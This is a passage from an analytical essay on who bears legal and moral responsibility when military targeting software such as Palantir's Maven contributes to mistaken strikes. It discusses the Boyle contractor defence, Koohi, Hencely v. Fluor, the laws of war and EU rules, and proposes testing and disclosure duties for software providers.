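3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

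The Court reasoned from a law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence but not for its discretionary decisions. Choosing a military design is such a decision, because officials have to weigh safety against combat effectiveness. If juries could hold companies liable for building what officials chose, the companies would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for decisions that Congress meant to protect.

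The conditions on approval and conformity ensure that an official considered the feature in dispute. Without the warning condition, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, because it might lose the contract by reporting it and would face no penalty for hiding it.

A supplier that designed the feature itself can still use the defence. The Court declined to adopt a stricter test that would also have required a company with a substantial part in the design to tell the government about safer alternatives it knew of. To use the defence, a provider therefore has to report that its default button leads to more mistaken approvals, but it does not have to suggest a better button.

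### Why off-the-shelf software fits badly

The opinion in Boyle gives two examples that matter more for software than the helicopter at issue in the case. In one, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law can require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still fulfil the contract. In the other, an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government has received what it ordered, but nobody in government chose which way the hatches open.

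The standard parts of a commercial targeting product resemble the stock helicopter in Boyle. If the Pentagon buys licences for a map that already shows labels without dates, officials may not have considered the missing dates. A screen that the company built to a detailed Pentagon drawing is closer to Boyle's hatch. Maven contains both standard and made-to-order parts, so a court might have to ask who chose each feature.

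Lower courts have disagreed about how many of the government's instructions to consider. According to the Congressional Research Service, one appeals court appeared to consider the Army's maintenance procedures as a whole in 2003, when it protected a company that had failed to find a faulty helicopter tail fin. In 2010 another considered only the specifications for the feature in dispute, and refused to let precise instructions on one part provide "an umbrella of protection for an entire project". Under this narrower approach, which fits the reasoning in Boyle better, 50 pages of requirements about encryption would not protect a company from a claim about a missing date.

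Selling software as a commercial product therefore puts the company at a legal disadvantage. The company avoids long negotiations over specifications, but those negotiations would have produced the best evidence that the government chose the design. Frequent updates make this worse, because a specification that an official approved in January may no longer describe the interface in June.

### A defect the company knew about

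Suppose an update makes the map show the date somebody last edited a site's record instead of the date somebody last inspected the site. The company's own trial finds that most analysts mistake the edit date for the inspection date, but the company tells nobody. The analyst who checks the warehouse takes a recent edit for a recent inspection, and the strike kills the people unloading food there. Whether the company can use the defence depends on what the Pentagon approved and what it knew.

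| What the Pentagon approved or knew | Condition that matters | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The contract asks for a map of targets and does not mention dates | Approval | Defence fails |
| The contract requires the inspection date, but the screen shows the edit date | Conformity | Defence fails |
| Officials approved the edit date without knowing about the trial | Warning | Defence fails |
| Officials read the trial results and kept the screen | All three met | Defence succeeds |
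| Officials approved the edit date, and the company never ran a trial | Warning, but only if the company knew of the danger in some other way | Defence probably succeeds |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the Boyle rule. The rule removes a reason to hide known dangers, but a supplier only has to report dangers it knows about, so it can still avoid having much to report by never testing its screens with users.

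A company that loses the defence can still win the case, because the families have to prove that the screen caused the deaths. Suppose the trial comparing the two screens found that analysts wrongly approved 10 out of 100 outdated targets with the old screen and 20 out of 100 with the new one. About ten of those 20 errors would have happened anyway, so the chance that the new screen caused any particular one is around 50%. Civil claimants have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so even a doubled error rate would fall just short without further evidence, such as a log showing that the analyst opened the record and relied on the date.

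### Flight 655 in court

The hypothetical families face a bigger obstacle if they are foreign civilians whom US forces attacked in a war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed claims by relatives of people who died when the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The relatives accused the government of operating the ship negligently and several companies, including RCA, General Electric and Computer Sciences Corporation, of supplying a defective Aegis system.

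The judges rejected the argument that the case was too political for a court, since they could award damages without telling the Navy how to fight. But they held that the government was immune, because Congress had not allowed claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The clashes with Iran counted as a war for this purpose even though Congress had not declared one. The immunity applied whether those who chose the target had acted "wisely or foolishly".

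The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court held that the same wartime exception pre-empted the claims against them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that the United States owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force in war, and that making its contractors liable would create such a duty indirectly. The passengers were not enemies in any ordinary sense, so the rule evidently also covers people whom the military mistakes for enemies. Because the judges dismissed the case at this stage, no trial examined whether the Aegis displays were defective.

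A federal trial court in California went further in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (C.D. Cal. 1993). Six Marines had died in the 1991 Gulf War when a Maverick missile from an American aircraft hit their vehicle. Their families alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that the missile differed from its approved design, and wanted to see the company's evidence. The court dismissed the case before they could see it.

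The court reasoned that Boyle's protection should extend to manufacturing defects in advanced weapons that have no civilian equivalent, because the government is closely involved in making them. It also reasoned that tort law does not belong in combat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court thought that the government could discipline its own suppliers, that compensation would leave some war victims better off than others, and that fear of lawsuits might make suppliers too cautious.

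The argument about advanced weapons fits decision-support software poorly, because companies sell similar software to civilians. It is also questionable when the defect is a simple production fault. In 2013 a federal court in New Jersey allowed a claim over a defective machine gun to proceed, reasoning that a factory mistake is not a government decision. A programming error is a similar mistake if it removes an inspection date that the specification required the screen to show.

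Secrecy can also stop such a case. In Bentzlin, senior officials invoked the state secrets privilege over the missile's capabilities, the aircraft's tactics and the military's orders. A family suing over a targeting screen would need similar information, including the record the analyst saw and the reasons for the strike.

### What did Hencely v. Fluor change?

After *Bentzlin*, several courts protected contractors whenever the military had integrated them into combat activities under its command. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

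The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where Fluor provided logistics. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative employed by one of Fluor's subcontractors. He killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, an American soldier who confronted him. The Army had cleared Nayeb for work despite knowing about his past in the Taliban, but its investigation found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor. Fluor had let Nayeb take tools he did not need and walk around unescorted, against the base's rules.

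The Supreme Court held that federal law did not block Hencely's claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. It said that protection for wartime decisions covers a contractor only if its conduct can reasonably count as the military's own. The lower courts now have to consider Hencely's case, which is still undecided.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone...* (2026) concludes that the Supreme Court's decision also overrides the broader tests used by two other federal appeals courts. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* said contractors would have to show "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy". A software company can no longer defend itself just by saying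 that the military used its product in a war.

The opinion also repeats that Boyle generally does not protect stock products, or features that the specifications do not address. Fluor was supplying services, so these remarks were not essential to the ruling, but they will encourage claims over commercial software.

The Hencely opinion does not mention Koohi, and it is unclear how much of Koohi still applies. Companies can argue that the Navy decided to fire on Flight 655, and that a duty of care towards the people under fire would interfere with that decision. Families can reply that they were challenging the companies' design, and that Hencely requires a court to ask whether the Navy chose that design. A court would then have to decide whether the Navy's brief review of RCA's written requirements counted as approving a display that did not show an altitude trend.

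Until courts settle this, American troops hit by friendly fire have a clearer route to compensation than foreign civilians. Koohi's reasoning about people under attack does not obviously apply to an American pilot whom a Patriot battery shoots down by mistake. Koohi would apply directly to a claim by a family in Minab, and the family would also have difficulty proving what Maven displayed.

Justice Samuel Alito warned in his Hencely dissent that juries would judge military strategy, because companies would defend themselves by blaming commanders. Contractors might also weigh a commander's orders against what a jury could say years later. The result could be unfair under South Carolina law, because a company that shares the blame with the military might have to pay all the compensation, since the military is immune. In a state with that rule, a provider whose screen contributed only slightly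 to a fatal strike could also have to pay the full amount.

The last objection is the most persuasive for decision support, where a typical error involves old data, a hurried reviewer and a poor display. But it supports limiting a company's share of the damages, not protecting a company that hid a fault. The government can also promise in a contract to reimburse a supplier for its liabilities. Congress could go further and restore broad protection by statute, or it could write the limits in Hencely into law.

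### What do the laws of war require of companies?

The laws of war put the main duties on states and the people who fight for them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

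Interfaces matter to this duty because they affect what is feasible. If the headquarters has a recent photograph of the warehouse and the software can show it, failing to look at it is hard to excuse. But the state cannot pass its duty on to a supplier, and the treaty gives victims no claim against a company. An army that wants a screen that supports proper verification has to write this into the contract.

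Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not specify whether this requirement covers decision-support software.

The argument for reviewing decision support software is that "means or method" is broader than "weapon", and that software which proposes targets can change how an army fights as much as a new missile can. The argument against is that the duty could then extend to every map and radio, and that the legality of a strike depends on what people do with the advice. A reasonable rule would be to review only software whose output regularly influences whom or what the military attacks. That would include Maven's target rankings but not its fuel calculations.

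Even a state that accepts this could approve the defective warehouse screen. A legal review determines whether the law prohibits a system's use, and lawful software can still mislead a tired analyst. Reviewers would need trials with real operators to find that problem. The provider could help by sharing its test results, but it has to do so only if a contract or domestic law requires it.

Company staff are criminally liable only in extreme cases. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and a supplier's employee does not normally command the soldiers who carry out an attack. An employee could be guilty of assisting a war crime, but the court's statute requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

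Other courts have convicted suppliers who knew what their customers were doing. In 1946 a British military court convicted two senior figures at the firm that supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. Dutch courts later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals used to make mustard gas. An engineer who designed a confusing date field has done nothing comparable. The officer who used it honestly believed that the warehouse held missiles, and the crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Executives would be in much greater legal danger if they learned that a customer was deliberately using their software to attack civilians and kept supplying that customer.

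Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every business should look for ways its products could harm people, act on what it finds, use its influence over customers to prevent harm, and help remedy harm it has caused or contributed to. In armed conflicts, companies should also respect the laws of war. A provider following these principles would test how analysts read the date before anyone used the screen in a war, whereas Boyle only requires it to report what it already knows.

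The principles are not binding, and a victim cannot sue under them. They are most useful as a standard that investors, employees and governments can apply when questioning a company, or that a buyer can copy into a contract.

### How civilian law treats foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, to account for how people use them. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override them. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system's recommendations inform human decisions. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse and monitor their products after the sale.

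The EU AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to employers and armies must still follow the Act when it sells to employers. It could give armies the same safeguards at little extra cost, but the Act doesn't require it to.

Even for civilian uses, the main high-risk duties were originally not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

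The EU's new product liability directive lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Injured people have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

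Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no military exclusion, so an injured European soldier might be able to bring a claim under it. It is much less promising for victims of a strike abroad, because a court might apply another country's law and the company could argue that a deliberate military act caused the damage, not its product.

American car regulators took a similar view of foreseeable misuse without a law about AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said in 2016 that a partly automated driving system could be defective if it failed to allow for foreseeably distracted drivers. When the agency later investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, it treated drivers' predictable failure to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention as a design problem, even though Tesla's instructions told them to do both.

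In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024, after further crashes involving cars that had received the update, the agency opened another investigation into whether it was adequate. A regulator can therefore force a change to an interface without first proving that the interface caused a particular death, but it still has to test whether the change works.

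### Should military suppliers have the same duties?

The best argument for extending these duties is that the company often knows things about its product that the buyer cannot easily discover. Drivers and target analysts can both come to trust an accurate system too much, and a warning in the manual is unlikely to prevent this. The military exclusion also leaves people with the least protection where mistakes are most deadly. Drivers can sue, complain to a regulator or buy another car, but people harmed by a strike did not choose the product and may have no court to turn to.

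Without a common duty to test, a provider that spends six weeks testing a screen with operators could also lose a contract to one that promises delivery next week. If every bidder had to test, none would gain an advantage by skipping the tests.

There are also serious arguments against such demands. A longer check that is sensible in an office could get soldiers killed during a missile attack. An elected government is better placed than a civilian regulator or a jury to make that trade-off. Publishing a system's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them. If the possible damages are large and unpredictable, smaller suppliers may leave the market, which would make the military even more dependent on a few companies.

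Boyle's argument about cost is weaker for commercial products than it first appears. The government would pay for some of the liability through higher prices, but a company that chose the design could reduce that cost by improving the screen, and could then offer a lower price. If officials insisted on a dangerous feature for military reasons, suing the company would only raise the price.

Most of these objections apply to making companies liable for the outcome of a strike, and are much weaker against a duty to test and to tell the buyer the results. A company can report to cleared officials that most analysts misread the date without publishing the fact or second-guessing a commander. The military could still accept the risk in an emergency. Congress could reinforce the duty by limiting Boyle's protection to companies that had tested the feature with realistic users and disclosed the results,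 so that companies would no longer benefit from skipping the tests.

Such a rule would need to define adequate testing. If the definition is too loose, companies will claim the protection after a short demonstration with rested volunteers. One that is too strict could delay an urgent correction to a misleading screen by weeks, while analysts keep using the uncorrected version. An exception for urgent corrections would help, provided the company reported the change immediately and tested it afterwards.

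## How should responsibility be divided?

A company may have done something wrong even if a court decides it owes nothing for the warehouse strike. The people who build, command and study these systems give four main answers to how responsibility should be divided, partly because they are thinking about different decisions.

### Is the customer responsible for how it uses the tool?

During the war with Iran, the BBC asked Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, about the risk that hurried commanders would tell their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley said this was a question for military customers, who decide "who gets to make what decision", and added, "That's not our role." In the interview, which MyJoyOnline republished, he called Maven a "support tool" and said the military must remain responsible for using its output.

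There are good reasons for this view. Armed forces have the legal authority to use force. They also know the threat, the rules of engagement and the other intelligence on a target, much of which a company's engineers may not be allowed to see. An engineer who second-guessed a strike would usually know less than the commander and have no democratic mandate. This view also gives investigators a specific person to question. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

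Palantir has made a similar argument about data. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a 2020 blog post in which the company called itself "a data processor, not a data controller" and said its customers direct how they use its software.

The person who makes the final decision can only weigh what they know, and the company designed much of the screen they learn it from. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed leaves very little time to verify targets and that people who hand their critical thinking to software become reliant on it. Mosley replied that faster decisions were a consequence of greater efficiency. That is partly right, because a commander can use the hours saved to check targets instead of adding more, but nobody has a reason to use them to check a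 label that looks current.

Palantir has accepted more responsibility than Mosley's answer suggests. Palantir (2025) told a human rights organisation that it was "our responsibility" to build workflows "informed by our customers' obligations under the laws of armed conflicts". In a separate response, it quoted its own blog post saying that providers of technology used in lethal force "bear a responsibility" to confront the ethical concerns about how customers apply it.

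These statements are consistent with Mosley's if he meant only that the military decides who may approve a strike. If so, he was right, but he did not address the design of the approve button. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes in May 2026 that the system was "adaptable to the requirement of the military". Janes understands that parts of it can connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target. The military chooses how much to automate from the options Palantir has built.

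### Are designers responsible for mistakes they could predict?

Cummings argues that people who design decision-support systems have ethical responsibilities beyond those of designers whose products only act on the physical world. In her view, deciding how much to automate is an ethical choice as well as a technical one, because it affects whether users still feel accountable.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, adapt the trolley problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In their version an AI model selects the track, and they say that having "only" designed the model would not relieve the designer of all moral responsibility.

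This example shows less about decision support than it seems to, because nobody is standing at the lever. In a closer version, a railway worker holds the lever and looks at a screen that marks the side track as empty. That information is eight years old. The worker still makes the choice, but because the designer left out the date, even a careful worker has no reason to hesitate.

A design choice also affects far more decisions than one operator's lapse does. A company that knowingly supplies a more misleading screen accepts the extra mistakes that result. A lawsuit may fail because it is hard to prove which deaths the screen caused, but that does not excuse the company morally.

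Critics can reply that almost any misuse looks predictable after an accident. Operators are trained professionals who can reject a system's advice, and a company cannot anticipate every classified use of its product. Without some limit on responsibility, providers would be to blame every time an operator misread their product's output.

It is reasonable to hold designers responsible only for mistakes that a realistic trial would have revealed and a practical alternative would have made less common. The missing date meets both conditions. Under this limit, designers would not be responsible if a spy falsified the record, or if an army bought a tool for planning aircraft maintenance and used it to choose whom to kill.

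### Are training and organisation the main causes?

Kahn argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it. Armed forces may be able to manage those risks better than civilian companies, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and they have decades of experience with highly automated systems under pressure.

The Minab strike strongly supports this view. Lawfare blames a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection" rather than the use of AI. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also told Albergotti that finding the right balance between people and machines would be a crucial part of future training.

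However, an armed force cannot train people to watch for a fault it does not know about. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias also failed to reduce errors of omission, the kind officials described at Minab. Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they do today when ships run aground or planes crash. The McCain is a discouraging precedent because only the ship's officers lost their posts.

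Defenders of this view can answer that buying and testing software are organisational tasks too, so the Navy should have found the problem before it accepted the screens. That is fair, and Kahn herself wants better-designed systems as well as better training. But military testers depend on what the provider tells them, so a provider that withholds a known fault makes that fault harder for them to find.

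### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

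One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, or lost lift. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. All 228 people on board died.

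French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the pilots among the causes, along with the crew's training and responses, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish notes that an autopilot meets American certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. If a provider of targeting software promises only to leave the decision to a person, it has the same advantage, because the software has worked as promised as soon as somebody clicks "approve".

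The idea of a moral crumple zone can excuse operators too much. Elish herself says the pilots of Flight 447 should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She also studies how the press and the public assign blame, not how courts do, and relies mainly on coverage of a few famous accidents.

Sometimes the technology gets the blame, as it did when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Technicians saw nothing more informative than the message "Malfunction 54", and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the software had plainly failed to do what its makers intended, and that inquiries had months to establish this before the accidents became public. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when software works as designed, as the Vincennes inquiry said Aegis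 did.

Blaming the machine can also protect commanders. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, mentions only AI as a cause in its headline, but its text gives equal weight to outdated intelligence and to staff cuts, which had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Someone who read only the headline would not know that officials had made those cuts.

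Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes and that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Under her argument, investigators need only compare the blame a person receives with the control that person had. The dismissals after the McCain collision fit her description well, but the Vincennes case fits less well because the Navy did not discipline any of the crew.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

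People in these debates use "responsible" in at least three senses. Someone is *causally* responsible if something they did or failed to do contributed to the harm. They are *morally* responsible if they could reasonably have known about the danger and acted differently. They are *legally* responsible if a court, regulator or military authority can hold them to account under a rule.

A person or organization can be responsible in one sense and not in another. A clerk who accurately recorded the warehouse as missile storage ten years ago helped cause the strike but did nothing wrong. A company that hides its trial results acts wrongly even if, by luck, nobody dies. The US government can kill civilians through carelessness in wartime and still be immune from claims by the victims' families.

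Palantir's defence over Minab mixes these senses. According to Erfan, the company told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault for the strike. That may be true if it means Maven did not cause the strike, but it would not settle whether Palantir had allowed staff to believe that Maven checked for old information.

Compensation is a fixed sum, so if one party pays more, another can pay less, but blame is not divided this way. If a commander skipped a required check and a company concealed a fault, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had behaved well. Even if the government had promised to reimburse the company, the company would still have done wrong by concealing the fault.

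### Six tests for each actor

Six questions help to decide how much moral responsibility each company, agency, commander or operator has:

1. Control: could they have changed the feature that contributed to the mistake?
2. Knowledge: what did they know about the hazard?
3. Foreseeability: should they have expected people to misuse or over-rely on the product in this way, even if nobody had reported it?
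4. Claims: what did they lead the buyer, or their own staff, to expect?
5. Correction: could they have fixed the product, withdrawn it or warned its users after delivery?
6. Duties that cannot be transferred: did they have a duty that no contract or software could take over?

Some combinations of answers matter more than others, though the answers do not add up to a score. An actor with both control and knowledge has the least excuse. Someone who knows about a problem but cannot fix it should tell those who can, as the analyst who noticed the school in Minab tried to do. An actor with control has a duty to find out about problems, so a company cannot escape blame by never testing its screens. A company that promised a check has to provide it, even if checking would otherwise be the customer's job.

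The sixth question mostly concerns commanders, who must verify targets and judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Ringquist and Thompson write that software can inform a commander's deliberation but cannot replace it. Providers also have duties they cannot disclaim, such as the duty not to conceal a known fault.

How much responsibility falls on the analyst checking the warehouse depends on the working conditions. If the record's age was one click away and the analyst had ten minutes, missing it was partly the analyst's fault. If the screen hid the age and the headquarters allowed 20 seconds per target, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who made those choices.

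### Model supplier, integrator and data owner

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics should name the specific system they object to, because criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Blaming "the AI company" is similarly vague when one organisation supplies the model, a second builds the product and a third owns the data.

The *model supplier* controls how the model behaves and is best placed to know its typical errors. The New York Times reports that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A supplier in that position has little control over whether a map omits a date, but much more over whether the model's summaries keep a phrase such as "not confirmed since".

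The *integrator* decides how the parts fit together. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). An integrator is therefore the company best able to test whether a fluent summary, an old record and a crowded map mislead people when used together, even if each seems acceptable on its own.

The *data owner* has to keep the records accurate. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main US target database. The Office of Senator Kaine says that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised concerns. A model supplier could not have corrected that entry.

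One organisation can have several of these roles. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies Maven's vision models, and a headquarters that builds its own tool on a language model becomes an integrator. If an armed force downloads an openly available model, the supplier can publish the model's limits but cannot update the downloaded copy, so the integrator becomes responsible for correcting that copy.

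Every model supplier, whatever its position on military work, should have to disclose what errors it knows about, how it tested for them and what changes with each new version. Anthropic set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI agreed to "lawful operational use", but neither position shows whether the company told the Pentagon how its model might mislead an analyst.

### Patriot, McCain and Minab

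The table applies the six tests to three cases. "Missing" marks questions that the published evidence described here does not answer.

| Test | Patriot, 2003 | USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the feature | Raytheon modernised the software; the Army made automatic engagement the default. **Missing:** who approved the rules for classifying targets | Northrop Grumman built the touch screens; the Navy did not consult its human-factors specialists. **Missing:** who first proposed replacing the throttles | The military ran the database and set the pace; Palantir built the platform. **Missing:** whether Maven showed the record's age |
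| Knowledge of the hazard | Tests and exercises had revealed the risk of misidentifying aircraft. **Missing:** what Raytheon told the Army | Crews regularly disabled the touch screens and ignored fault warnings. **Missing:** whether Northrop Grumman knew | An analyst noted the change in 2019, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings. **Missing:** whether Palantir knew what staff expected of Maven |
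| Foreseeability of the misuse | High for the Army, which trained crews to trust the software; lower for the false track behind the F/A-18 loss | High, because the design went against the specialists' principles | High for the military, which had found target data 10 or 20 years old in Syria. **Missing:** any trial of how staff interpret a lack of warnings |
| Claims made to the buyer | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing**, apart from public praise by Palantir's technology chief after the strike |
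| Ability to correct after delivery | Needed changes to software, displays and training. **Missing:** what the contract required | Shown in 2019, when the Navy announced simpler screens and physical throttles | The military could correct the entry; Palantir reportedly added a new check after the strike |
| Duties that cannot be transferred | The Army's duty to train crews about known faults; commanders' duty to take precautions | The captain's duty to navigate safely; the Navy's duty to provide rested, trained sailors | Commanders' duty to verify targets. **Missing:** whether anyone used formal vetting |

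Most of the missing evidence concerns the companies. Investigators interview crews and reconstruct the last minutes before a failure, while contracts, sales presentations and internal test results usually stay private. The gaps therefore do not show whether the companies behaved well or badly.

The evidence supports assigning the Army a large share of the responsibility for the Patriot accidents, because it trained crews to trust a system with known weaknesses. Raytheon's share depends mainly on what it reported and whether the Army would pay for a correction. The McCain collision is the clearest case of shared responsibility for a design, because the Navy's contractor built controls that the Navy's own specialists would have had grounds to reject.

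If the anonymous accounts of the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings are accurate, the strongest case at Minab is against the data owners and commanders. Palantir's share of responsibility would grow if Maven hid the record's age, if its training material implied that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, or if Maven proposed the target. EconoTimes attributes that last claim to Bloomberg, but Erfan's summary of the same investigation describes a warning that never appeared, which is a different failure.

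According to Erfan, Palantir later gave Maven the ability to "re-review underlying intelligence" and flag problems that human reviewers had missed. Erfan treats this as an admission that the company was fixing a gap. The new feature shows that Palantir could build such a check, but not that anyone had asked for one before the strike. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage repairs.

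The new check also changes what Palantir is responsible for, because users now have a good reason to expect Maven to find old information. Suppose staff catch 60 of every 100 outdated entries, so 40 get through. If the new check catches half of those 40, only 20 get through. But if staff stop checking and the software catches half of all 100, 50 get through. Palantir therefore needs to tell users how many outdated entries the check misses, and of what kind.

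### What should providers have to do?

The six tests lead to six duties for any provider whose product regularly influences whom or what a military attacks:

1. Disclose known limits before the sale and before each update, because the buyer cannot prepare for a hazard that only the provider knows about. The disclosure should give error rates for different conditions and list what the product does not check, such as whether a building's use has changed.
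2. Test the product with realistic users and planted errors, because over-reliance is foreseeable. The model supplier can test the model's answers, but the integrator has to test the finished screen.
3. Show the age and source of the data wherever the provider controls the display, and say so when either is unknown.
4. Claim only what the tests support. The Brennan Center notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. A company that advertises a feature for flagging outdated targets should say what share of them it finds.
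5. Report incidents and near misses to the military and to the other suppliers whose components may be involved. This includes cases in which the software worked as designed but people misunderstood it.
6. Correct a reported fault by an agreed date, or explain in writing why not. If the customer insists on a riskier setting, the provider should record its objection and the evidence for it.

Several of these duties resemble advice that Palantir (2023) gave in response to a Pentagon request for ideas on responsible AI. It recommended labelling AI-derived data with its provenance, keeping audit logs and breaking down test results by scenario to find patterns in the failures. It also recommended comparing an unexpected output with those of earlier versions to find out whether an update had caused it. The document does not show which of these features Maven had in 2026, but it makes it hard to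 argue that nobody in the industry could have thought of them.

Palantir's recommendation to require users to acknowledge the limits of AI before they get access to certain tools deserves more scepticism. The acknowledgement may help a new user, but a similar warning did not stop the students in Skitka's experiment from following wrong instructions. It also creates a record that the user knew the risk, so it could turn the user into a moral crumple zone without making them better at spotting errors.

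For these duties to work, the military must give the provider enough information to design a useful test, pay for corrections it requests, keep its records current and give operators time to act on a warning.

### Secrecy, command and over-warning

Providers have to make these disclosures only to the buyer and the people who use the product, and cleared staff can do that on classified networks, so secrecy, though a reasonable objection to publication, does not prevent them. The military can also remove the target and location from an incident report and still give the company the software version, the wrong output and the warning that failed to appear. Informing allies is harder, because NATO also uses Maven and the United States may not want to share a fault that it discovered during a secret operation.

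Too much secrecy can also keep a military from learning from its mistakes. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources say the Pentagon and Central Command have increasingly used classification to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share. One source complained that this prevents them from covering "each other's weaknesses".

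Some officers may worry that giving companies more responsibility would reduce the commander's own. A commander could say that the company had tested the product and nobody had warned of a problem. This worry deserves to be taken seriously because, according to Cummings, people may come to treat the computer as another member of the group and pass some of their responsibility to it.

The six duties limit this danger because none of them lets a company approve a target. Disclosure would make the commander more accountable, since an officer who has read that the software does not check a building's current use cannot later claim to have assumed it did. A commander whom the company misled would rightly have a better excuse.

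Companies might also protect themselves by warning about everything. A manual that lists 300 limitations could satisfy a lawyer without helping the people using the system. The operator would then take the blame for ignoring a warning that the company never expected anyone to read.

A provider should get credit for a warning only if a trial shows that it helps operators catch more errors without making them reject much more good advice. The provider should also monitor how often operators dismiss the warning in practice, if the military can share that information. If operators nearly always dismiss it, the provider has the same duty to correct the warning as it has to correct any other fault.
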